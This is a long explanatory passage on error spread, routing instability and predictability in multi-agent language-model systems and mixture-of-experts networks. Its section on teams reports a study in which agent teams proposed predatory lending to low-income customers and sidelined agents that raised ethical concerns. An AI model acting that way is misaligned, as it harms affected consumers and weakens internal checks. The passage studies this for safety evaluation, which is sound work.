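Niu and colleagues give an example with 32 agents, p = 0.65 and τ = 0.12, in which a target accuracy of 90 per cent requires at least 16 neighbours per agent. If q is one third, a network with between 16 and 24 neighbours per agent is accurate enough and still keeps errors from spreading. If q is one sixth, errors do not spread even in the complete graph. If q is two thirds, errors spread in any network with more than 12 neighbours per agent, so no network meets both requirements.

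Some experiments suggest that an intermediate density of connections can be best. Niu and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Shen and colleagues, who replaced one agent's output with a correct or incorrect one and measured the effect on the team's final decision. Moderately sparse networks could suppress errors while passing on useful information.

In simulations of the contagion process, Niu and colleagues counted an outbreak when at least 7 of the 32 agents had asserted the claim. When the number of neighbours increased from 16 to 30, the share of runs with an outbreak rose from 4.6 to 19.6 per cent with q at one third, and from 26.6 to 58.4 per cent with q at two thirds. Under the theory, 30 neighbours is above the threshold when q is one third, but most of those runs had no outbreak, so in a team of this size the risk increases gradually around the threshold.

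They also ran a test with six copies of xAI's Grok 4.3. Each copy received an answer from its own source, with a stated reliability between 74 and 90 per cent. It also received a false answer from any neighbour that had accepted that answer, with a stated reliability of 80 per cent. In all 420 decisions, the model chose the answer with the higher stated reliability, or said it was unsure when the two were equal.

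On average, an agent with the false answer persuaded 0.67 neighbours in a ring, 1.33 when it had four neighbours and 1.67 in the complete graph. These numbers follow from the design. Two of the six sources were less reliable than 80 per cent, so a third of the neighbours accepted the false answer in every topology. Agents that rejected it sent nothing, so the test could not show any benefit from extra links. The test confirms that the model can follow the rule, but it doesn't show how often agents adopt one another's mistakes when nobody states how reliable they are.

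### When agents stop being independent

The accuracy calculation assumes that the agents' opinions are independent. If every pair of opinions has a correlation of r, n of them average out errors only as well as about n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.1, the 17 votes in the example count for about 6.5, and no number of votes can count for more than 10. Ten independent votes with p = 0.65 are right about 83 per cent of the time, so by this measure no number of links would reach the target of 90 per cent.

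Communication can increase the correlation that already exists among copies of one model, so dense links may reduce the diversity that makes a vote useful. In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) looked for this loss of diversity in three agents that ran the same DeepSeek model and evaluated one another's answers. Each agent could choose among five approaches to a problem, such as working step by step or starting from evidence. After each comparison, it became more likely to use the winning approach and less likely to use the losing one.

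In a chain of evaluations, the estimated influence of the first agent's preferences had almost vanished after three steps. When three agents all evaluated one another, each began to concentrate on fewer approaches. Liu measured diversity by entropy, which is highest when an agent uses all five approaches equally often. Entropy fell by 0.9 to 1.6 per cent over 20 rounds.

This is weak evidence because the change is small and the fully connected version had only one run. Liu also replaced the evaluators with coin flips and found shifts of about the same size, because an agent that randomly rewards one approach will drift too. In one comparison, the average shift was 0.149 with real evaluators and 0.169 with coin flips. The paper's spectral threshold, which Liu calls "nearly tautological", doesn't help. Its matrix includes each agent's full influence on itself, so any loop of influence between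 agents puts the spectral radius above one.

It is also unclear whether such a loss makes the answers worse. In a small test, three different models solved 9 of 30 programming problems after a chain of evaluations, up from 5. With so few problems, the increase could be due to chance.

Another of Liu's experiments suggests that links can sometimes preserve diversity. When three evaluators voted on an agent's answers, its preferences shifted about 69 per cent less than with one evaluator. The evaluators' biases may have partly cancelled out, but the comparison with coin flips again makes the result hard to interpret. A majority of three coin flips is equivalent to a single flip, yet three real evaluators shifted the agent's preferences less than coin flips did.

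### Does every link add influence?

The prediction that denser networks spread more errors assumes that each new link is as strong as the existing ones. An agent with ten neighbours then has five times the total influence of an agent with two. Niu and colleagues also considered senders that each have a fixed amount of influence, b, and divide it among their neighbours. In that case, an agent that asserts a false claim causes an average of qb others to assert it, however many neighbours it has.

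If each of the six agents with δ = 0.5 divides a total influence of 0.4 equally among its neighbours, every link has a β of 0.2 in the ring, as before, but only 0.08 in the complete graph. The error then shrinks to 0.9 times its previous size each round in the ring, the star and the complete graph, so adding links no longer makes it spread.

Dividing each column of a matrix by its sum always gives the matrix a spectral radius of one, and so does dividing each row by its sum. The result therefore also holds if each reader divides a fixed amount of attention among the messages it receives. This assumption is more natural for language models, because an agent can send the same message to ten readers without weakening it. A fixed sender budget suits systems that limit how many messages an agent may send.

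Dense networks can even be more stable than sparse ones if each module divides a fixed total strength among its inputs. For a large system with random couplings and a self-damping of 1, May's criterion limits the strength of each of a module's k inputs to 1/√k. If the module divides a total strength of c equally, each input has a strength of c/k, so c can be as large as √k. The limit on c rises from 2 with four inputs to 10 with a hundred, because more of the inputs cancel out when a module averages over many.

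In a small team, a complete graph can also tolerate stronger coupling than a ring or a star. Suppose that in each round, each of six agents keeps half of its deviation and subtracts c times the average deviation of its neighbours. In a ring, neighbouring agents can drift in opposite directions and push each other further, so the ring is unstable if c exceeds 0.5. The star has the same limit, because its centre can drift one way and the other agents the opposite way. In the complete graph, each agent reacts to the average of all five others, whose deviations mostly cancel in such a pattern, and the graph stays stable up to c = 1.5. If the agents use the sum of their neighbours' deviations instead of the average, the limits on c are 0.25 for the ring, 0.22 for the star and 0.3 for the complete graph, so most of the complete graph's advantage comes from dividing the influence among neighbours.

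Niu and colleagues tested divided influence only in simulations. The threshold was the same at every density, as the theorem requires, but the share of runs with an outbreak varied from 15.8 to 28.2 per cent when qb was 1.2. Dividing influence therefore removes the effect of density on the threshold, but density still affects how far a particular error travels.

The codeword experiment weakly suggests that language models fall between the two assumptions, though much closer to divided attention. The fitted β was 0.92 in the chain, where each reader had one source, and 0.37 in the complete graph, where each had four. If every link added the same influence, β would have stayed near 0.92. If readers had divided a fixed amount of attention, it would have fallen to 0.23. The evidence is weak because the fits rest on few trials and nearly every agent ended up infected. A developer could test the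 two assumptions directly by showing an agent the same false claim from another agent, along with different numbers of unrelated messages.

### Choosing links for the task

Sparse links suit work in which agents receive claims they cannot easily check. If a software team splits a project into stages, an agent writing code usually has to trust the design's description of a data source, and having more agents read the design mainly spreads any mistake in it further. A chain of agents has few links but still readily passes on persistent errors, so the team also needs a check between stages that raises δ, such as looking up the source before any code depends on it.

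Dense links are more useful when each agent has a different piece of weak evidence and none can reach a reliable answer alone, as when a diagnosis depends on several separate records. They also suit problems where a correct answer is hard to find but easy to verify, since a single agent that finds it can convince the others.

For many tasks, a team can get the benefit of many opinions without loops. If 17 agents answer separately and send their answers to one agent that takes the majority, none of the 17 reads another's mistake before answering. The limit Niu and colleagues derived doesn't apply here, because it covers networks in which links run both ways and every agent has to be accurate. This arrangement needs a reliable central agent, and it works only if the team needs one final answer. If the agents have to keep working from a shared picture of the situation, the answer has to go back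 to them, which creates a loop again.

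## How stable are modular neural networks in practice?

Much of the theory above concerns networks whose connections are random or built to satisfy a proof. Developers of large neural networks train the connections instead, and "stable" can then mean three things. Training is stable if the network keeps improving as its parameters change, without suddenly getting worse. A single computation is stable if a small change in the input, or in the numbers inside the network, causes only a small change in the output. Behaviour in use is stable if small disturbances do not change the course of the generated text. Farid treats these as three linked processes that run at different speeds. Every new token requires a full pass through the layers, and training slowly changes those layers.

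### How a router chooses experts

A mixture-of-experts layer receives each token as a list of numbers, x. Its router computes a score for every expert i,

z_i = w_i · x + b_i,

where training sets the numbers in w_i and b_i. The router keeps the k experts with the highest scores and gives each a weight

g_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j),

where the sum covers only the chosen experts. The layer's output is the weighted sum of their outputs, Σ_i g_i E_i(x).

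Suppose the scores of four experts are 2.000, 1.001, 1.000 and −1.000, and k is 2, so the first two experts run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 4, the layer's output is 1.81. A slight change in the input then raises the third score from 1.000 to 1.002. The third expert replaces the second, and if it outputs −4, the layer's output falls to −0.35.

A change of 0.002 in one score moved the output by more than 2. If the two scores had been within a millionth of each other, a change of two millionths would have had the same effect, so the layer's gain has no upper limit and the small-gain theorem does not apply. But the jump is small if the two experts produce similar outputs for the token or if the borderline expert has little weight.

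Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, calculated how often inputs come close to such a switch. Nearly all the risk comes from ties between two experts. Halving the distance that counts as "close" halves the share of inputs near a two-way tie, but quarters the share near a three-way tie. They also calculated that an input drifting at random has at least a 32 per cent chance of having crossed a switch by the time its typical displacement equals its starting distance from the nearest one.

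One method removes the jumps by letting experts just below the cut-off contribute with a weight that rises smoothly from zero. This activates half an extra expert per token on average. In a small language model with 16 experts, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, fell from 35.5 to 34.4 on unaltered text and from 44.2 to 42.9 on deliberately altered text. Both improvements are about 3 per cent, so the method did not help noticeably more on altered text than on unaltered text.

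In another version, Tran Huu and colleagues phased the smoothing out before training ended, so the finished model had the usual jumps. Its perplexity was 34.6. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from easier training, and the jumps did little harm to average performance.

### Favoured experts attract more tokens

Training adds a reinforcing loop between the router and the experts, like the one in the two-way pair of modules at the start. An expert that happens to receive more tokens early on gets more training and becomes better at handling them, so the router sends it even more. The other experts get less training and fall behind, which can leave some almost unused.

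The older remedy, in use since 2017, is a balancing loss, a penalty for uneven use of the modules that developers add to the training objective. Suppose the rest of training pulls towards imbalance with strength p, and the penalty pushes back with strength α times the imbalance. The two cancel when the imbalance is p/α. A larger α reduces the imbalance but never removes it, and interferes more with learning to predict text.

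DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2024, relies mainly on another method. Each expert has a bias, which the router adds to the expert's score when choosing experts but leaves out when calculating their weights. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of each overloaded expert and raises the bias of each underloaded one by the same fixed amount. These corrections accumulate, which engineers call integral control, until the expert is no longer persistently above or below its share of the load.

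If the fixed step is 0.0001, an expert that needs a correction of 0.05 gets it after 500 updates. A step of 0.01 takes only five updates, but the correction then keeps overshooting. In the original tests, *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) found slow convergence with the smaller step and fluctuating biases late in training with the larger one. *ID Balancing* (2026) describes the same trade-off between speed and precision and recommends corrections that grow with the error.

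Hou and Yurtsever (2026), in *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, tested a rule of this kind. If an expert's fair share is r tokens and it receives L, its bias changes by

K(r − L)/r.

Suppose that, for small deviations, each unit of bias changes the relative load by s. Each step then multiplies the imbalance by 1 − Ks. The imbalance shrinks toward zero if Ks is between 0 and 2, but swings more and more widely if Ks is above 2, so the controller can itself cause instability, like the room controller that overreacted.

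Hou and Yurtsever trained small models on books for 16,500 steps and then switched abruptly to computer code for another 16,500. The table shows the results at the end of training for models with 64 experts per layer, with eight used per token. An expert counts as nearly unused if it receives less than 1 per cent of its fair share.

| Balancing method | Load of busiest expert (fair share = 1) | Experts nearly unused | Perplexity |
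|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.08 | 16.3% | 3.30 |
| Balancing loss | 2.27 | 0.06% | 3.29 |
| Bias, fixed steps | 1.80 | 0% | 3.31 |
| Bias, steps that depend on the error | 1.40 | 0% | 3.30 |

Without balancing, the busiest expert in a layer processed about 88 per cent of all tokens, when an equal share would have been 12.5 per cent. Control theory predicted the order of the methods well. But perplexity hardly changed, so severely uneven routing did not make these models worse at predicting text, although the unbalanced version was run only once. Balance still saves time when the experts run on separate processors, because the others have to wait for the busiest one.

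The control loop is also less exact in practice than in theory. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, fixed steps bring every expert's load to within E − 1 tokens of its target, where E is the number of experts. With 64 experts, that is 63 tokens, a small fraction of a large batch, but the busiest expert in the table was 80 per cent over its share. During real training, both the router and the mix of tokens change from step to step.

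Balancing can worsen forgetting when developers continue training an existing model. Hou and Yurtsever trained a released model further on code, with and without balancing. All versions learned the code equally well, but those with bias adjustment lost more of their earlier knowledge. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the unbalanced model scored 50 per cent and both bias-adjusted models scored 46 per cent. Hou and Yurtsever suspect that the controller sends new tokens to experts that hold older knowledge, and that training then overwrites that knowledge.

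Some designs combine the remedies. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), for example, uses bias adjustment, a weak balancing loss within each text, and a penalty that stops the router's scores from growing without limit.

### When generation and training choose different experts

The most serious failures have occurred in reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses, software scores them and training makes the better ones more likely. Developers usually generate the responses with one program and train the model with another. Both programs use the same parameters, but they add numbers in different orders, so rounding gives slightly different results. When the choice between experts is nearly tied, these differences can change which ones run.

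Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often this happens in Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with one program and then ran the same text through the other. About 10 per cent of the routers chose different experts, and 94 per cent of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. If each of the model's 48 routers had an independent 10 per cent chance of choosing differently, over 99 per cent of tokens would have been affected, so the changes must be somewhat concentrated in particular tokens.

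These changes matter because the training method compares each token's probability under the current model with its probability when the response was generated. If different experts run, the comparison is wrong, and training may also adjust experts that weren't used to generate the response.

Ma and colleagues address this by replaying the routing. The generating program records which experts it used, and the training program uses the same ones but still calculates their weights itself. They tested this on mathematics in three set-ups of up to 180 training steps. With GRPO, a standard training method, the runs collapsed at steps 60, 105 and 120, but none of the runs with replay did. In the set-up that had collapsed first, replay raised the best average score from 62.2 to 71.8. Replay slowed training by about 3 per cent.

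By the time of the earliest collapse, the two programs' probabilities differed by more than a factor of two for over 10 per cent of tokens. With replay, the figure stayed below one in 10,000. The mismatch had grown during training, which suggests that bad updates increase the mismatch and the mismatch makes the next updates worse. But a model collapsing for another reason might also show a growing mismatch.

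Routing can change even if both programs calculate identically, because every update alters the model. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a single update to a model in the same family changed roughly 10 per cent of the experts activated for a given response. They had previously replayed the old routing, but the paper proposed GSPO, a training method that compares the old and new probabilities of whole responses rather than of single tokens. If one token in a 10,000-token response becomes twice as likely, the ratio for that token doubles, while GSPO's average over the response rises by only 0.007 per cent.

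Ma and colleagues' results support GSPO as an alternative. It ran for all 180 steps without collapsing, even with no replay, and reached an average score of 66.8. Adding replay raised the average to 69.0.

Whether replay is necessary also depends on how much the model has changed since it generated the responses. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that training was most stable without replay when they used each batch of responses for one update and corrected for the difference between the two programs. When they split a batch into several updates, they needed both replay and a limit on the size of each change. They also point out that replay trains the model with experts its current router might not choose, so developers are training a slightly different network from the one that will run.

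Several later methods are designed to avoid this drawback. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) gives tokens less influence on training when their routing has shifted a lot, though reducing that influence too far slowed learning. *Router Drift Control* (2026) filters the training data according to routing changes instead of replaying old routes.

Replay does not always make a visible difference to training. In *Relax* (2026), it reduced the mismatch between the programs by about 38 per cent, but runs with and without it followed the same reward curve. Since the runs without replay were learning normally, this test could not show whether replay prevents collapse. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a training system that offers replay, warns that replay may have limited effect when generation and training run at the same time, because the two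 then differ for many other reasons. *Stale but Stable* (2026) reports improvements from replay but says its results do not establish a single causal path. Routing differences are common, and removing them has prevented some collapses, but a model can have many of them and still train well.

### Networks that reuse the same layers

A looped transformer passes its state through the same block of layers several times. This repetition makes it easier to analyze using fixed points and Lyapunov exponents than a network where every layer is different.

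*Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) describes the layouts of two such models. Ouro-1.4B applies its whole stack of 24 layers four times. Huginn-0125 has two opening layers, a block of four layers that it repeats 32 times, and two closing layers. Huginn's repeated state starts as random noise, and every repetition receives the output of the opening layers, whereas Ouro receives the text only at the start.

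*Lyapunov Spectral Analysis of Loop Transformer Dynamics*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, calculated Lyapunov exponents in many directions for both Ouro and Huginn. Ouro was mildly chaotic, while Huginn converged in every direction.

A one-number example shows why repeating the input helps. Suppose the state follows h(t+1) = 0.8h(t) + 0.3e, where e represents the text. After 32 repetitions, less than a thousandth of the starting noise remains, and the state is close to 1.5e. Without the 0.3e term, the state would approach zero and the network would lose the text along with the noise. Similarly, if Ouro converged to one state from every start, it would give the same output for every text. Its final state must therefore depend in some way on its starting state. Several attractors would be enough for this, without chaos.

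Repeating the input does not guarantee convergence. According to the Lyapunov analysis, Huginn converges because the component that adds the input back and the first layer of the block have large effects that almost cancel. Such a balance could be delicate. For example, if one component stretched differences fivefold and the other shrank them to 0.19 of their size, together they would multiply a difference by 0.95. If the first stretched 10 per cent more, the factor would be 1.045 and the loop would be unstable. Huginn's balance seems sturdier, since its largest exponent settled early and changed little across eight training checkpoints.

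The result for Ouro conflicts with *Looped Latent Attention* (2026), which found that successive repetitions became more alike in both models and took this as a sign that they approach a fixed point. That method compares consecutive states in one run, but two nearby runs can separate even while each changes less and less between repetitions. However, Ouro stops after four repetitions. With an illustrative exponent of 0.1 per repetition, a small difference would grow by only about half in that time, so mild chaos doesn't show that the model's answers are unreliable.

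Two networks with the same design can also behave differently. *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* (2026) found that some trained looped networks settle and others keep moving, depending strongly on their initial parameters. Limiting the spectral radius of the linear part of the update does not determine which happens, because the nonlinear part also matters.

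Models that converge may also perform better. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) changed an Ouro-style model into a Huginn-style one in controlled steps, and the full Huginn design did better on all ten benchmarks. In versions with experts, it also spread the load more evenly across them. This comparison tested the designs, so it does not show that convergence caused the improvement. The released models also differ in training. According to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), Ouro's developers trained it to make a prediction after every repetition, while Huginn's trained only its final output.

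### From one computation to a whole response

Huginn's convergence happens within the calculation of a single token. That token then becomes part of the input for the next calculation, which creates a second loop around the first. When the choice between two tokens is close, as it sometimes was in the committees described earlier, a tiny difference left over from the inner loop can still determine which one is chosen.

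*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) analyses this outer loop by feeding back an average over possible next tokens instead of a single choice, so that the state changes smoothly. Each step multiplies a small difference between two states by a matrix that depends on the network's sensitivity, the spread of the next-token probabilities and 1/T, where T is the temperature. Chaos is impossible if the largest factor by which a step can stretch such a difference is below one on average. If that factor is above one, chaos is possible but not certain, because the next step may shrink the direction that the previous step stretched most.

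Farid measured ordinary language models from the Pythia family and found that training makes each layer stretch small differences more, but also makes consecutive layers stretch them in less aligned directions. Multiplying together the largest stretch of each layer would therefore overestimate how sensitive the trained network is.

Running a mixture of experts as an online service can also create an unintended connection between customers' requests. The service processes many requests together, and Ma and colleagues explain that a change in their number can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. One customer's request can therefore alter the rounding in another's. If two experts are nearly tied, this can switch which one the model uses and change a word in the answer, even at a temperature of zero. It is unclear how often this happens, because the figure of 10 per cent compares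 two different programs, not the same server at different times. Zheng, Liu and colleagues argue that the probability of a whole response changes much less than the probabilities of its individual tokens, because the model can still write fluent text with different experts. If so, an operator could predict the general quality of the answers better than their exact words.

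## Can tests of the parts predict the whole?

Suppose a system has ten modules that each work correctly on 99 per cent of tasks, and the system succeeds only if all ten do. If the modules fail independently, the system succeeds on 0.99¹⁰ of tasks, or 90.4 per cent. If they all fail on the same tasks, it succeeds on 99 per cent. Every module scores 99 per cent in both cases, so testing the modules separately cannot show which case applies.

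The difference is much larger when modules are supposed to back one another up. Three reviewers that each miss 1 per cent of serious bugs will together let through one in a million if their misses are independent, but one in a hundred if they all miss the same bugs. Copies of one language model often act alike, so they may well be closer to the second case.

Both calculations assume that a module works as well in the system as it did in its test. In the system, its inputs come from other modules and may not resemble the test inputs. If the difference in inputs lowers each module's success rate to 95 per cent, ten independent modules all succeed only 60 per cent of the time.

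The usefulness of the tests also depends on what the developer wants to predict. Average performance over many tasks is usually easier to predict than the outcome of a single run, and ruling out a rare failure is even harder.

### When every part is known

Someone who knows exactly how every module works and how the modules connect may still be unable to work out what the system does in the long run. Kauffman's Boolean networks are the standard example. A state is a fixed point if updating the network leaves it unchanged, so checking a given state takes one update. But deciding whether a network has any fixed point is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. No known method solves every large problem of this kind in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists think none exists.

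The proof is short. The best-known NP-complete problem is to decide whether a logical formula φ can be true for some combination of its variables. Build a network with one part for each variable, which simply keeps its state, and one further part y that follows

y(t+1) = φ(x) OR NOT y(t).

If the variables make the formula φ true, y switches on and stays on, so the network is at a fixed point. If they make it false, y flips at every step. The network therefore has a fixed point exactly when some combination of values makes φ true, so a fast method for checking whether any network has a fixed point would also check whether any formula can be made true. Parts with two inputs each are enough to calculate φ, so the problem can be just as hard for very sparse networks.

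This result concerns the worst case. A network without loops always has exactly one fixed point, and working through the parts in order finds it. A contracting system under a constant input also has exactly one. The difficulty comes from asking about all starting states at once. If the starting state is known, a computer can forecast the next thousand steps of a deterministic network by simulating them.

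An average over many networks can be easy to calculate even when a single network is hard to analyze. In a Kauffman network whose rule tables come from fair coin flips, each of the N parts has a 1/2 chance of keeping its value, so a given state is a fixed point with probability 1/2^N. There are 2^N states, so such networks have one fixed point on average, however many inputs each part has. Finding out whether a particular network has one may still take impractically long.

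### Predicting a group from one agent

For language models, a simple test of one agent can mislead even about averages. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, by Flint, Aiello and colleagues, used the word-matching game described earlier to compare the word a single agent prefers before any interaction with the word groups settle on.

Interaction in groups of 24 sometimes strengthened the agents' preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created one where single agents had none. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Single agents from all four models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", and groups of GPT and Llama agents settled on "his".

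These results are possible because an agent's choice depends on what it remembers. Suppose an agent with an empty memory picks each word half the time, but one that remembers a mixture of the two picks the first word 60 per cent of the time. Testing an agent with an empty memory would show no preference. In a group, most agents soon have mixed memories, so the group drifts towards the first word.

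More thorough tests of single agents do predict what large groups will do. The tables of agents' choices mentioned earlier cover all 1,365 possible states of an agent's memory. Let x_k be the share of agents in memory state k, and let P_k(i, j) be the chance that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting one in state j. In a very large group,

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

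Every number in P comes from tests of single agents, and the equation matches simulations of large groups. The simpler test failed because it covered only one of the 1,365 situations. Covering every situation soon becomes impractical as the number of words grows. With ten words instead of two, there would be about ten billion situations, and an agent that reads ordinary text can face far more.

The equation describes very large groups, but the outcome of a single run with a small group remains uncertain. When GPT agents chose between "White" and "African", groups of three that reached agreement settled on "African" 60 per cent of the time. This rose to 72 per cent for groups of ten, 98 per cent for a hundred and practically 100 per cent for a thousand. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A developer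 who tests a group of ten therefore cannot assume that a group of a thousand will behave the same way, even though the larger group may be easier to predict.

### Teams that are less ethical than their members

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams on twelve tasks that were closer to real work. In the main comparison, all the agents ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Ten of the tasks asked for a business proposal, and each of these tasks drew on a case in which a US agency had taken action against a company. The other two were software tasks, one about recommending news and one about treating patients with sepsis. The researchers scored each solution on how well it met the business goal and how ethical it was. For the proposals, the ethics score measured how closely they followed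 the principles Anthropic publishes for its models.

On average, teams did better on the business goal and worse on ethics than single agents. Shen and colleagues describe a task in which a bank wanted to make more money from consumer loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, because this would be predatory lending, and proposed financial health programmes instead. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans with automatic refinancing. It scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

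Refusals receive a perfect ethics score, but they account for only 22 per cent of the average gap. Human raters who scored a sample of 74 proposals also found a gap, although a smaller one. They gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the language model that did the main scoring.

Records of the teams' work suggest two reasons. Agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting costs, often ignored ethical limits that were not in their own instructions. Agents that raised concerns got no reply, and the others then stopped emailing them, which removed the connections that could have corrected the plan. If each of ten agents would independently refuse a task 90 per cent of the time, and the rest carry on without those that refuse, all ten would refuse only 35 per cent of the time. The team would therefore usually do a task that a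 single agent would usually refuse.

Shen and colleagues varied the size, roles and connections of 90 teams of 3 to 16 agents and found no strong effect on the gap. The choice of model mattered much more. The table, calculated from their regression results, shows how ethics scores changed when they replaced Opus 4.1 with the newer Opus 4.5.

| Task | Change for a single agent | Change for a team |
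|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | +0.07 | +0.50 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.02 | +0.17 |
| News recommendations | +0.21 | +0.21 |

For the proposals and the sepsis task, the single-agent changes are too small to distinguish from chance. Someone who tested only single agents would have judged the two models about equally ethical, although their teams behaved very differently. But single agents running Opus 4.1 already scored high on the proposals, which left little room for improvement. A harder test of single agents might have revealed the difference.

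The gap almost disappeared with Opus 4.5 in two of the three settings, and OpenAI's models had no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams. The researchers also chose tasks in which profit conflicts with ethics, so their results do not show how often teams go wrong in ordinary work. The results are good evidence for the narrower conclusion that testing one agent for safety is not enough to certify a team.

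### Forecasting how well a team will do

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to predict team performance. The study covers 260 combinations of model, task set and design, using nine models and six task sets that range from financial analysis to software repair. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and their outputs are joined without being compared. In a centralised team, one agent assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate. A hybrid team has a central agent, but the other agents also communicate directly with each other.

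The same models could do much better or much worse in a team than alone. On financial analysis, centralised teams succeeded 63.1 per cent of the time, compared with 34.9 per cent for single agents. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, teams of independent agents succeeded 17.0 per cent of the time, compared with 56.8 per cent for single agents.

Kim and colleagues then fitted an equation with 20 parameters to the results. Its inputs include the model's general ability, the number of agents and tools, a single agent's score on the task, and measures of coordination such as how often agents exchange messages. For combinations left out of the fitting, it explained 37.3 per cent of the variation in success rates. Its typical errors were therefore only about 21 per cent smaller than those from always guessing the average.

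A simpler equation that used only the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents explained 36.0 per cent. The measures of coordination therefore added very little, perhaps because Kim and colleagues gave each design a single set of values for all tasks. Measuring ability by single-agent performance on the six task sets, instead of by a general index, raised the full equation's figure to 41.3 per cent.

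The equation was better at choosing a design than at predicting its success rate. It picked the best design for 87 per cent of the combinations left out, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice. But these combinations came from task sets that the equation already covered. When the researchers left out an entire task set, the equation predicted success rates poorly.

It also wrongly predicted that a hybrid team would do best at web research with each of three newer models. The predicted success rate was 56 per cent, but the hybrid teams reached 39, 44 and 40 per cent, and another design did better each time. Over all 15 predictions for these models, the average error was 7.7 percentage points. Guessing 42 per cent every time would have given an average error of 4.6 points, though nobody could have known that figure in advance.

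A simple rule, that teams add little once a single agent solves more than about 45 per cent of the tasks, was more reliable. It was correct for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task set in software repair and command-line work. The rule uses a test of one part to predict the whole, but the single agent has to attempt the same tasks as the team.

Kim and colleagues also estimated how much each design amplifies errors. The last column of the table shows each design's average failure rate divided by a single agent's.

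| Design | Success rate | Error amplification in the agents' work | Relative failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |

The amplification of 17.2 estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the text agents produce. It does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers, which would be impossible when single agents already fail more than half the time. Kim and colleagues put the increase in final failures at a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3, and the average success rates imply a lower factor for three of the four designs. Independent agents exchange no messages, so errors spreading between them cannot explain their high figure, but they also lack a step that removes errors before their outputs are combined.

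### Finding the cause afterwards

When a forecast fails, developers can still try to find out what went wrong. Cemri and colleagues proposed MAST, a widely used classification of failures, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), its data consist of more than 1,600 annotated records from seven popular software frameworks. MAST has 14 kinds of failure in three groups, covering the system's design, misalignment between agents and poor checking of results. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists examples such as repeating steps, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input.

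The last two cannot occur in a test of one agent. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough to prevent all these failures, because a badly organised team can fail even if its members are capable. Opus 4.5 is a partial counterexample, since the new model nearly closed the ethics gap in two settings without any change to the organisation.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that developers may be able to predict the likely kind of failure from a team's design. In one case, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, later agents in a chain did not check the evidence they received. A third case did not fit any single MAST category. The paper explains these failures after they happened, which is only weak evidence that someone could have predicted them.

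Other researchers try to identify the agent and the step that caused a failure. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes Who&When, a collection of annotated failures for testing such methods. Some methods are based on whether a run would have succeeded if one step had been different. Another trains a model on runs into which researchers inserted known faults. Most methods rely on the record of the run and do not explicitly use the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others.

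Such a method can look good at finding the agent responsible for a failure and still be of little help in finding the mistake. With four agents and 50 steps, a blind guess names the right agent 25 per cent of the time but the right step only 2 per cent. Randomness in the system also makes replaying a run less informative. If a team succeeds 30 per cent of the time anyway, one success after changing a step is weak evidence that the step caused the failure. Developers would need to replay the run several times with the change and several times without it.

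A failure may also have more than one cause. If a planner misreads the task and a reviewer fails to notice, correcting either error could save the run. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) therefore allows several labels for one failure. Its classification is also meant to help developers detect failures early, but it is based only on conversations that ended in a wrong answer, and the same warning signs may be common in successful ones. If a tenth of all runs fail, and a sign appears in 80 per cent of failed runs and 40 per cent of successful ones, only 18 per cent of the runs with that sign will fail. *DCFA* (September 2026), which proposes another method of finding causes, still describes the question of why agents depart from their intended course as a critical gap in research.

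### How many tests would rule out a rare failure?

The most direct way to forecast a system's average performance is to test the whole system. If it succeeds on about half of 100 typical tasks, its true success rate is probably within ten percentage points of the result. But with a success rate of one half, the outcome of the next task is as hard to predict as a coin toss, unless some feature of the task indicates whether the system will succeed.

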